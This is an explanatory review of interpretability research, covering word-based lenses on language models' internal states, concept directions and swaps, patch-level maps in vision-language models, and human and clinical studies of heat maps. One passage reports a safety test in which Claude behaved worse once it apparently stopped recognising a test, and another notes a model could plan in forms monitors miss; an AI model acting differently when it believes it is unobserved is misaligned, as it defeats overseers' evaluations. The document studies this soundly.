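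A failed intervention can mislead too, because a second detector may do the same job, like the dog's other eye in an occlusion test.

The label on a direction can also be wrong. The "spider" direction might contain a little of "eight", in which case the swap would work by changing the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing a swap of the intermediate word with a swap of the answer. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model works out the number from the animal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team repeated the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, found the control convincing for Claude, but in Qwen the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he looked at.

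Interventions on longer outputs are harder to interpret. In one safety test, suppressing words such as "fake" and "fictional" made Claude more likely to behave badly, apparently because it no longer recognised the situation as a test. Nanda points out a simpler possibility, which is that suppressing a word also makes the model less likely to write it, and what the model has already written influences what it does next.

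Researchers can intervene on the concepts of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in a similar way. If a concept has strength z and direction d, subtracting z × d from a patch's state removes it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Samuel Stevens and colleagues built tools for doing this to image transformers. A user guesses from the highlighted patches what a concept stands for, turns it down, and checks whether the classification or segmentation changes as expected. This improves on only looking at the images that activate a concept most strongly, because the test can show that the guess is wrong. But a concept's direction may also contain something that usually occurs with it, such as water with boats. A change in the answer would then show that the direction matters, but not that the user has named it correctly.

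### Words that are present but not needed

An Anthropic experiment separates what a model represents from what it uses more clearly than a heat map does. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

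Without the swap, "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readouts for all of these tasks. The display correctly showed each time that the model had recognised the language, but the word affected only some of the answers. The pattern held across eight passages.

A word readout can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no number words appeared in the readout. When researchers asked it how long the lines were, numbers in the forties appeared. Swapping these for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke lines. The model must have used information about length in both cases, so an empty readout is poor evidence that a model lacks a piece of information.

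Gurnee and colleagues call the states that a few word directions can describe the "J-space". Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the model's states beyond what random directions would explain. To test how much this small part matters, the team averaged the model's state for each unspoken step over many prompts, then split the average into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part produced the predicted answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the team also kept the J-space part from changing in later layers.

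They also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every position in a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest word directions, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a given text. Sonnet 4.5 became so much worse at translation, summaries and analogies that it scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on maths problems fell less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to store them internally.

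These results support the claim that the lens finds states the model needs for multi-step reasoning. They are less precise evidence than the swaps, because removing ten directions in many layers at once could also disturb other things, though removing random directions did much less damage.

### How far to trust the lens

In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain nothing that words could describe or contain something the lens fails to translate. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to them, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

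The lens can also name only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", a trick in which a text contains hidden instructions for a model, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. More abstract concepts may be spread over many words or not appear at all. A list also doesn't show how its words are related. The team recommends the lens for monitoring models but doesn't consider it sufficient, because a model could plan something in a form that the lens misses.

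Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, considers it strong evidence that language models have a kind of working memory, in which they store intermediate results for later layers to use. But he expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there, so he recommends it more for finding hypotheses than for confirming them. He also thinks errors matter more when researchers use the directions to change a state than when they only read it. His team's version for Qwen needed just 25 prompts and reproduced several of the findings.

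An independent test on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, was less favourable to the Jacobian lens. It measured how high each lens ranked the word the model went on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Computing the Jacobian lens from 150 texts instead of 30 didn't help.

That doesn't contradict the findings on Claude. If the model is about to say "eight", a lens that shows "spider" scores worse on this measure even though it is working as designed. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words up to five places ahead, which is more troubling. But the test didn't cover unspoken steps or swaps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The test also showed how such comparisons can mislead. A trimmed version of the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only by listing commas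 and other common tokens whatever the text was about.

### Sentences instead of words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an internal state in sentences and then reconstruct the state from those sentences alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The sentences can express relations and longer concepts that a list of single words can't.

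Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind need far more resources and carry a greater risk of confabulation, meaning invented details with no basis in the state. Such details could survive training if they barely affect the reconstruction. For example, a description might mention "a spider in an old barn" when nothing in the state concerns a barn, but the reconstruction might depend mainly on the word "spider". One could test a detail by deleting it from the description and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse.

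In a comparison in which AI agents investigated models' behaviour, the Jacobian lens was about as helpful as natural language autoencoders in some cases and much less helpful in others, such as finding out why a model had switched languages. Nanda finds the comparison useful but isn't sure that the answers used for scoring were right. A fluent sentence is easier to believe than a list of words, and it doesn't show which parts are invented.

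### Words over image patches

Many models that answer questions about pictures consist of an image network, a language model, and a small projector that connects them. The projector turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers that the language model processes like a word, so both lenses work on patches too. Software can write the highest-scoring word over each patch, or colour the patches by their score for a single word such as "cat".

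Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, report that the logit lens often produces poor maps on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They suggest that the patches lose their connection to the image as the language model mixes them with text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the image usually comes before the question in such models, and a token can't receive information from later ones. It seems more likely, as they also suggest, that nothing keeps the patches in a format that matches the vocabulary, because ordinary training scores the model only on the text it writes.

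Their remedy is to train the model on the maps themselves. For a picture of a cat, they add a penalty:

penalty = average of −log p("cat") inside the cat's box + average of −log(1 − p("cat")) outside it

The new maps fit the objects much more sharply, and the model makes fewer false statements about images. But the retraining optimized for this fit, so the fit is weak evidence that the maps are faithful. The maps also describe the retrained model, not the original.

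The choice of lens can reverse the conclusion. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) attached an image network to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters that had never processed images, and trained only the projector. They then coloured each patch of a photograph of a dog on grass by whether "dog" or "grass" scored higher. With the logit lens, "grass" scored higher everywhere in the early layers, and "dog" began to score higher on the dog only in the middle layers. This made it look as if the language model was gradually working out what the patches showed. With the Jacobian lens, the dog's patches already came out as "dog" by layer 12 of 78, while most of the grass patches came out as "grass".

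The Jacobian lens seems to be right here. A simple classifier trained on the projector's output could already separate objects from background almost perfectly, and the 78 layers of the language model added very little. The team also checked whether the lenses were biased towards one word. In photographs of cats, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cat's own patches until about layer 45. The Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats at every depth. Even so, this kind of map compares only two words, so it would label a patch of car as either "dog" or "grass".

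Lee and colleagues then added the "cat" direction to the image patches showing a dog. When the change was a fifth as large as the typical state, "cat" overtook "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 trials. Random directions and two other controls had this effect at most once. Adding the direction to the words of the question instead of the image had no effect. The altered model still gave the right colour for the animal in 11 of 12 trials, so the change was fairly specific.

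The same experiment failed on three smaller Qwen3 models. No strength changed the answer in more than 1 of 12 trials, although these models also recognised the animals correctly. The lens was worse at telling dogs from cats in these models, but Lee and colleagues note that a direction can be readable even where it can't change the output. So even if a word map looks right on one model, its directions may not work as controls on another.

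### Encoded but unused

When a model calls a red traffic light green, the image network may have missed the colour, or the language model may have failed to use it. To find out how often each happens, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in roughly 6,000 photographs.

For each patch inside the object's box, the method uses the logit lens to rank the vocabulary at every layer. The patch's score is the share of wrong alternatives that rank below the right word. If "red" ranks above 8 of 10 other colours, the score is 0.8. A small classifier uses the average scores from all layers to predict whether the patches contain the right answer. The question can't influence these scores because the patches come before it in the input. Comparing colours only with one another reduces the effect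 of words that score highly everywhere, which may be why the method works well even on Qwen2.5-VL, whose maps often look poor.

A further classifier, based on attention, checks whether the model has located the object. In 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the combined test found both the object and the right answer. Since the test can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by adding noise to the object and running the test again:

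share of errors with the information present ≥ 1 − (share not detected) / (share not detected after adding noise)

For example, if the test fails to find the information in 15% of errors, and in 60% after the noise, the limit is 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 75%. The actual limits are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

They hold only if the test is at least as likely to find nothing when the information is missing as when the object is noisy, which could be false. Suppose a model recognises a banana but doesn't encode its colour. The patches may still favour "yellow" because bananas usually are, so the test would find the right answer even though the colour isn't encoded. Noise that hides the banana removes this clue, so the test would fail more often on noisy images than on clear images whose colour the model doesn't encode. The calculated limit would then be too high.

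An intervention gives the claim some independent support. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from the text to the object's patches in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the test had found the information, compared with 12% of the other errors, but it also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. One would expect this difference in correction rates if the information was often present but unused. However, the objects in the first group may have been clearer, and three quarters of the errors in that group remained. The experiment also required people to mark the object beforehand.

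Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, propose a reason why models might ignore what they have encoded. They argue that training forces image patches to resemble text, which adds patterns typical of language and drowns out visual detail. To test this, they find the main directions in which the states of ordinary captions vary and remove these from each patch:

v_new = v − Σᵢ [(v − m) · kᵢ] kᵢ

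Here v is the patch's state, m is the average state for text, and the k's are the main text directions. After this change, simple classifiers recognised objects from the patches more accurately at every layer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52.8% to 45.6%. The captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there (75.1%, down from 77.9%), so some of the improvement may come from mentioning less. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share of captions with absent objects fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, without a drop in the share of present objects mentioned.

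## Experiments on whether overlays help people understand a model

An overlay can be right about the network and still mislead people. Only experiments with people can test for this, and they measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose a network answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow, and someone sees its answer for a husky on snow, along with a heat map. The person trusts the network if they accept its answer. They are accurate with the tool if they name the animal correctly. They have a correct belief about the model if they expect it to label other huskies on snow as wolves. A map with red on the dog's face could increase trust while leading the person to misname the animal and overlook the snow.

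### Predicting what the model will do

The main test for a correct belief about a model is simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. Experiments with people are hard to scale, so some researchers use language models instead. The paper warns that the language models can bypass the explanations, in which case a high score is no evidence that the explanations are good.

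People can get a high score for the wrong reason too, if they see the map for the same image whose answer they have to predict. A map that turned the top left corner red whenever the answer was "wolf" would give every answer away and explain nothing. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by showing maps only during training. Participants saw five images with the network's answers and maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. The measure of usefulness is

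utility = (share of answers predicted correctly after training with maps) / (share predicted correctly after training without maps)

If people predict 60% of the answers without maps and 75% with them, the utility is 1.25.

The team recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per condition. A control group saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the network at all. These are the percentages of answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests:

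| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Eye-catching regions | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The network that classified huskies and wolves relied on the background. It misclassified half of the images, so people who named the correct animal would have predicted only half of its answers. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion maps all significantly helped people predict its answers. This is good evidence that heat maps can help lay people discover a shortcut, at least when it fills much of the picture and the network has only two possible answers.

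The leaves came from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, while Grad-CAM's smaller gain was not significant. This may be because Grad-CAM's map is coarse, which is enough to separate snow from a dog but not to show that the network relies on the veins or the edge of a leaf.

No heat map helped people with the kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A viewer who sees red on an ear can't tell whether a pointed or a rounded ear counts in favour of "kit fox". They also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only three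 tasks and they differed in other ways too. If the explanation is right, overlays that name concepts should do better in such cases, but the experiment didn't include any.

The maps that scored best on deletion tests were not the most useful, and higher scores may even have gone with slightly lower usefulness. Faithful maps may be harder to understand, or the deletion scores may have measured faithfulness poorly. The second explanation is quite plausible, because such tests give conflicting results.

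### Judging whether a prediction is right

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested a situation closer to everyday use, where a person has to decide whether to believe a prediction. The researchers ran 19 online studies with 50 people each. Most of the studies used photographs of birds from 200 species. Few participants could identify the birds on their own, and the researchers hid the species names.

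They compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up the values in a heat map to get each class score. ProtoPNet compares parts of the bird with patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree does this in a series of yes-or-no steps. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

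| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked when the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The 67.2% in the first row is an average over 50 people, who varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24.3 points. That gives a margin of error of about 7 points. Even at the low end of that range, people believed most of the wrong predictions that came with a Grad-CAM map.

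In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the maps did little to help people spot errors, since belief was only about 5 points lower when the prediction was wrong. They conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. People may believe a computer's answer most of the time anyway.

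The team also asked participants which of the four species the network had chosen. When the network was wrong, people with Grad-CAM maps identified its choice 53.6% of the time but picked the right species only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The maps therefore showed many of them what the network had chosen without helping them identify the bird. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations based on parts of birds, scores these two abilities separately. Participants using its own method rated their confidence on a four-point scale, averaging 2.95 when they named the bird correctly and 2.32 when they did not, so they had at least some sense of when they were wrong.

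People's opinions of the explanations were more favourable than their results. Participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. They would also prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, with the higher figure for high-risk uses.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* relies on detailed ratings of vague qualities and hides the activation values that networks like ProtoPNet use to weigh their evidence. The objection is a fair reason to doubt *HIVE*'s results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, whose displays *HIVE* simplified. It matters less for Grad-CAM, where the main results come from simple choices made by participants.

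### Synthetic pictures against ordinary photographs

Researchers can also test simulatability for single channels by showing people pictures that strongly activate a channel and asking which of two new photographs also does so. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used this task to test synthetic pictures generated to maximise a channel's activation. As a simple baseline, they also used the ImageNet photographs that activated the channel most.

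In a laboratory experiment with 10 people, participants were right 82% (±4) of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% (±2) with photographs, where guessing would have given 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one example picture, accuracy was 65% with a synthetic picture and 73% with a photograph.

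Synthetic pictures might isolate what activates a channel better than photographs, which can also show things that merely occur with it. A channel's top photographs might all show dogs' faces even if it responds only to the eyes, and a synthetic picture might show just the eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for this advantage in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, with 323 online participants and two of the researchers themselves. They covered part of a photograph with a square in either of two places and asked which version activated the channel more. Online participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic pictures, 66% to 67% with other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples, with margins of error of 3 to 5 points. Synthetic pictures thus helped a little, but showed no advantage over other kinds of example.

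*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a much larger experiment to test whether newer networks are easier to understand. It collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic pictures were less helpful for all nine. Units in larger networks, or in networks trained on more data, were no easier to understand than those in GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison.

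This result seems to conflict with Cammarata's finding that better architectures made nearly all neurons in one layer interpretable. But he judged the last layer of retrained versions of one network, whereas this experiment sampled units from many layers of existing networks and asked strangers to make predictions. This experiment is stronger evidence of what ordinary viewers can learn from examples, though it assumes single units are the right things to explain.

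The 80% also comes from the easiest version of the task, which used the photographs with the most extreme activations. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures. People had evidently learned to recognise a unit's strongest activations and not much else. An overlay of a channel on an arbitrary photograph mostly shows weaker activations, so a viewer who knows the channel only from its strongest examples could easily misread it.

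### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The experiment with huskies and wolves suggests that heat maps can expose a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether heat maps also do this in a more realistic situation, where a person has to decide if a model is fit for use and may not know that anything is wrong.

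Researchers trained classifiers to rely on a planted cue, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the model's answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened no more than 10% of the time. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts.

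Participants saw one of three explanations or only the predictions. The explanations were SmoothGrad heat maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on concepts that someone has defined in advance. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
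|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject the shortcut model without a warning, and that only TCAV did so when people had been warned. That is right if rejection means a rating below 3. But among people who had not been warned, those with SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4, a difference the paper marks as significant. The maps seem to have made people hesitate without showing them what was wrong. The medians are also a rough measure. People who were warned but saw no explanation rated the shortcut model above the normal one, which is probably noise.

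The two experiments may be compatible. In the one with huskies and wolves, snow or grass filled the background, and people had 15 examples to learn a rule for choosing between two answers. To reject a model as unfit for use, people must notice the cue, suspect that it matters, and consider it serious enough to rule the model out.

Heat maps can also raise false alarms. On pictures of dogs with a tag added, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a scale on which 1 means identical. The maps of the shortcut model scored 0.71, and those of the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.76. A viewer who saw red on the tag would therefore have had no good reason to conclude that either model relied on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. However,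 its evidence is a computed score, and people don't always notice information that a program can find in a set of maps.

### Ratings, performance and scores

Studies of new methods often ask people what they think of the maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for instance, asked 65 graduate students how much they agreed with statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high rating shows that people find the map plausible, but not that their trust in the classification is justified.

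In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured ratings, performance and mathematical scores in the same experiment. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to see maps made with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps. They then estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified that class correctly and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

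Trust and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, and average trust in the maps was about 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5 for all three methods. But people with Grad-CAM maps made better estimates, off by 18.1 percentage points on average. The error was 2.2 points larger with guided backpropagation (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.2) and 3.2 points larger with LIME (1.3 to 5.1). For single photographs, the Grad-CAM group made wrong predictions 37% of the time. The LIME group did about 3 points worse, while the 2-point difference for guided backpropagation was not significant.

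Guided backpropagation came first on four of seven mathematical measures, including the deletion test, although it produces similar maps for different classes and can redraw a photograph even with an untrained network. People trusted it as much as Grad-CAM, which suggests that their trust had little to do with what the maps showed about the network.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether better scores went with better estimates among maps of the same kind. Estimates were better for guided backpropagation and LIME maps with better deletion scores, and for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps that were better placed on the object. But estimates were worse for LIME maps with better insertion scores. Each kind of map covered only 12 classes, so some of these links may reflect which classes happened to be difficult.

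The differences between the groups are fairly small, and the experiment can't show that any of the maps helped, because everyone saw maps. A ResNet-50 is right about three quarters of the time on ImageNet. If the photographs were typical of that dataset, someone who ignored the maps and always predicted "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time, which is reason to doubt that the maps helped.

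Evidence that explanations increase trust is mixed. Kares and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only about half of the studies comparing explanations with no explanation or random ones found a positive effect on trust.

### Experiments with clinicians

Doctors know much more about their images than online participants know about birds, so they might be better at noticing when a map makes no sense. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement, even though any benefit from practice would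 have favoured the maps, which came last.

The review also includes a clearly positive result for an alternative to heat maps called counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. In an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, these explanations did significantly better than LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

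Some of the positive results depend on which cases the researchers chose. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that explanations improved accuracy, but participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made them follow the advice more often, including blind trust, would have raised their accuracy.

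In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. The explanations were heat maps on the patients' chest X-rays. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one that the researchers had made systematically biased.

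Predictions and explanations from the standard model together significantly raised clinicians' accuracy, by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. That gain includes the benefit of the predictions, so it doesn't measure how much the heat maps helped. Biased predictions significantly lowered accuracy, by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps did not prevent the harm. This is the most direct evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model by looking at its heat maps.

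Another randomised experiment compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 US physicians, most of them still in training and 132 of them radiologists. One group saw boxes around the important regions of the X-ray, and the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Each physician judged eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation to imitate a good AI system, so the experiment shows how physicians react to such displays, not whether a real network's displays are faithful.

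| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was significant for correct advice but not for wrong advice, though each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Every physician received explanations, so the low accuracy after wrong advice can't be attributed to the explanations alone. The boxes led physicians to adopt the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers interpret as reliance without checking. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so asking physicians which display they found more helpful would have missed its effect on their decisions.

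## Overlays in hospitals and in automated vehicles

The boxes in that last experiment came from radiologists, but in a hospital the classifier itself produces the overlay on a chest X-ray, and that overlay may not mark the disease. The boxes on a car's screen usually surround real vehicles and pedestrians, but the part of the system that steers and brakes may not use them.

### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

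In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested how well heat maps locate disease. They compared seven saliency methods on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. One group of radiologists outlined each finding on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. A second group marked the same images, so the researchers could score both people and heat maps against the first group's outlines. One score was the intersection over union. The other was the hit rate, the share of findings for which the heat map's highest-valued point, or the single point the second group considered most representative, fell inside the outline.

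Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which is expected because its maps are enlarged from a coarse grid. Its maps located findings more accurately when the model was more confident.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, repeated the comparison with two networks that they had trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and the other was ViT-B/16, a transformer. On 520 findings from the Stanford benchmark, radiologists had a hit rate of 88.8%. Grad-CAM reached 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. These are the hit rates for all the findings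 that radiologists had marked at each site:

| Hospital | Marked findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Stanford | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| Hanoi (two hospitals) | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

The averages combine very different results for individual findings. DenseNet-121's map hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the NIH, but it hit a thickened lung lining only 5.3% of the time in Hanoi. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because an enlarged heart is big and always in roughly the same place.

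### What a miss can mean

When a map misses the outline, either the map is wrong about the network or the network relies on something outside the outline. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, but the network's design sometimes does.

Like ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as class activation mapping, except that it removes the negative values. If the map's peak lies outside the radiologist's outline, the cell at the peak still added the most to the score. That leaves two explanations. The cell's activation may have come from pixels elsewhere in its receptive field, or the network may have relied on something the radiologist didn't outline, such as a side effect of the disease or a marker that the hospital places on its X-rays.

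The transformer has no such guarantee, so the map itself is more likely to be at fault. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, Grad-CAM's values correlated only weakly (0.08 to 0.22) with those of two other methods, LIME and SHAP, which correlated more strongly with each other (0.51 to 0.62). This isn't proof, because LIME and SHAP could share a mistake.

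A heat map can also miss a radiologist's outline because the two follow different conventions. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026), which presents a classifier designed to be explainable patch by patch, points out that radiologists often outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while a heat map typically highlights only the edges that help the model most. Both are reasonable, but the map scores lower because it doesn't match the outline. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a search for fractures, where a radiologist would find it natural to examine the bones and odd to focus on the letter marking the left side of the body. If a network did rely on the letter, a map highlighting the bones would look right to the radiologist but misrepresent what the network used.

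A deletion test that compares the highlighted area with the outlined lesion can help to show which explanation applies.

### Convincing maps on wrong answers

Hospital teams who review a classifier before using it mostly want to know when it is wrong. A map that looked odd whenever the classifier was wrong would help them even if it located disease poorly.

*Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) checked this on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of X-rays from the Hanoi hospitals, in which several radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of finding. The researchers made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks. Even for correct answers, little of the attribution fell inside the boxes. The best network scored 0.153 out of a maximum of 1.

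They then audited the errors. In one type of false positive, the network named the wrong disease on an X-ray that showed a different abnormality from its list. It might, for instance, report pneumonia when there was only fluid around the lung. The maps for these errors put significantly more attribution on the real abnormality than expected by chance. A reviewer who saw diseased tissue highlighted could easily take it as support for the wrong diagnosis.

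Zain and colleagues called a missed finding "attentive" if the map still highlighted it and "blind" if it did not. For the only transformer among the three networks, 51.4% of misses were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart. The audit's rule for choosing which class to explain excluded three important findings, among them collapsed lungs. One network, a DenseNet-121, narrowly failed a weight-randomisation test, which makes its maps weaker evidence. They kept a correlation of 0.51 with the originals after its weights were scrambled, compared with 0.26 and −0.16 for the other two networks. Zain and colleagues present the audit as a source of warnings, to be used alongside ordinary error analysis.

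Chapagai and colleagues tested the same idea on 303,768 decisions per network at the three sites. They needed a measure that works without a radiologist's outline, so they used a program that finds the chest in each X-ray and computed what they call enrichment:

enrichment = (share of attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. For DenseNet-121, the typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, whether the finding was correct or wrong.

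To see whether enrichment could still pick out errors, they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 50%. They did the same for a simple measure of confidence, the distance between the model's score and the threshold for reporting a finding. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

| Hospital | Reported findings that were wrong | Success of enrichment | Success of confidence |
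|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 63.6% | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford | 47.1% | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Hanoi | 56.6% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

Enrichment helped detect errors only in Hanoi, and less than confidence did. Combining the two was no better than using confidence alone. The researchers fitted a combined error detector at the NIH, where findings with concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, findings with concentrated maps were wrong less often, so adding enrichment made the detector worse. The reversal probably came mostly from differences in which findings the model reported at each hospital and how often each was wrong, which a hospital can't know before it starts using the software.

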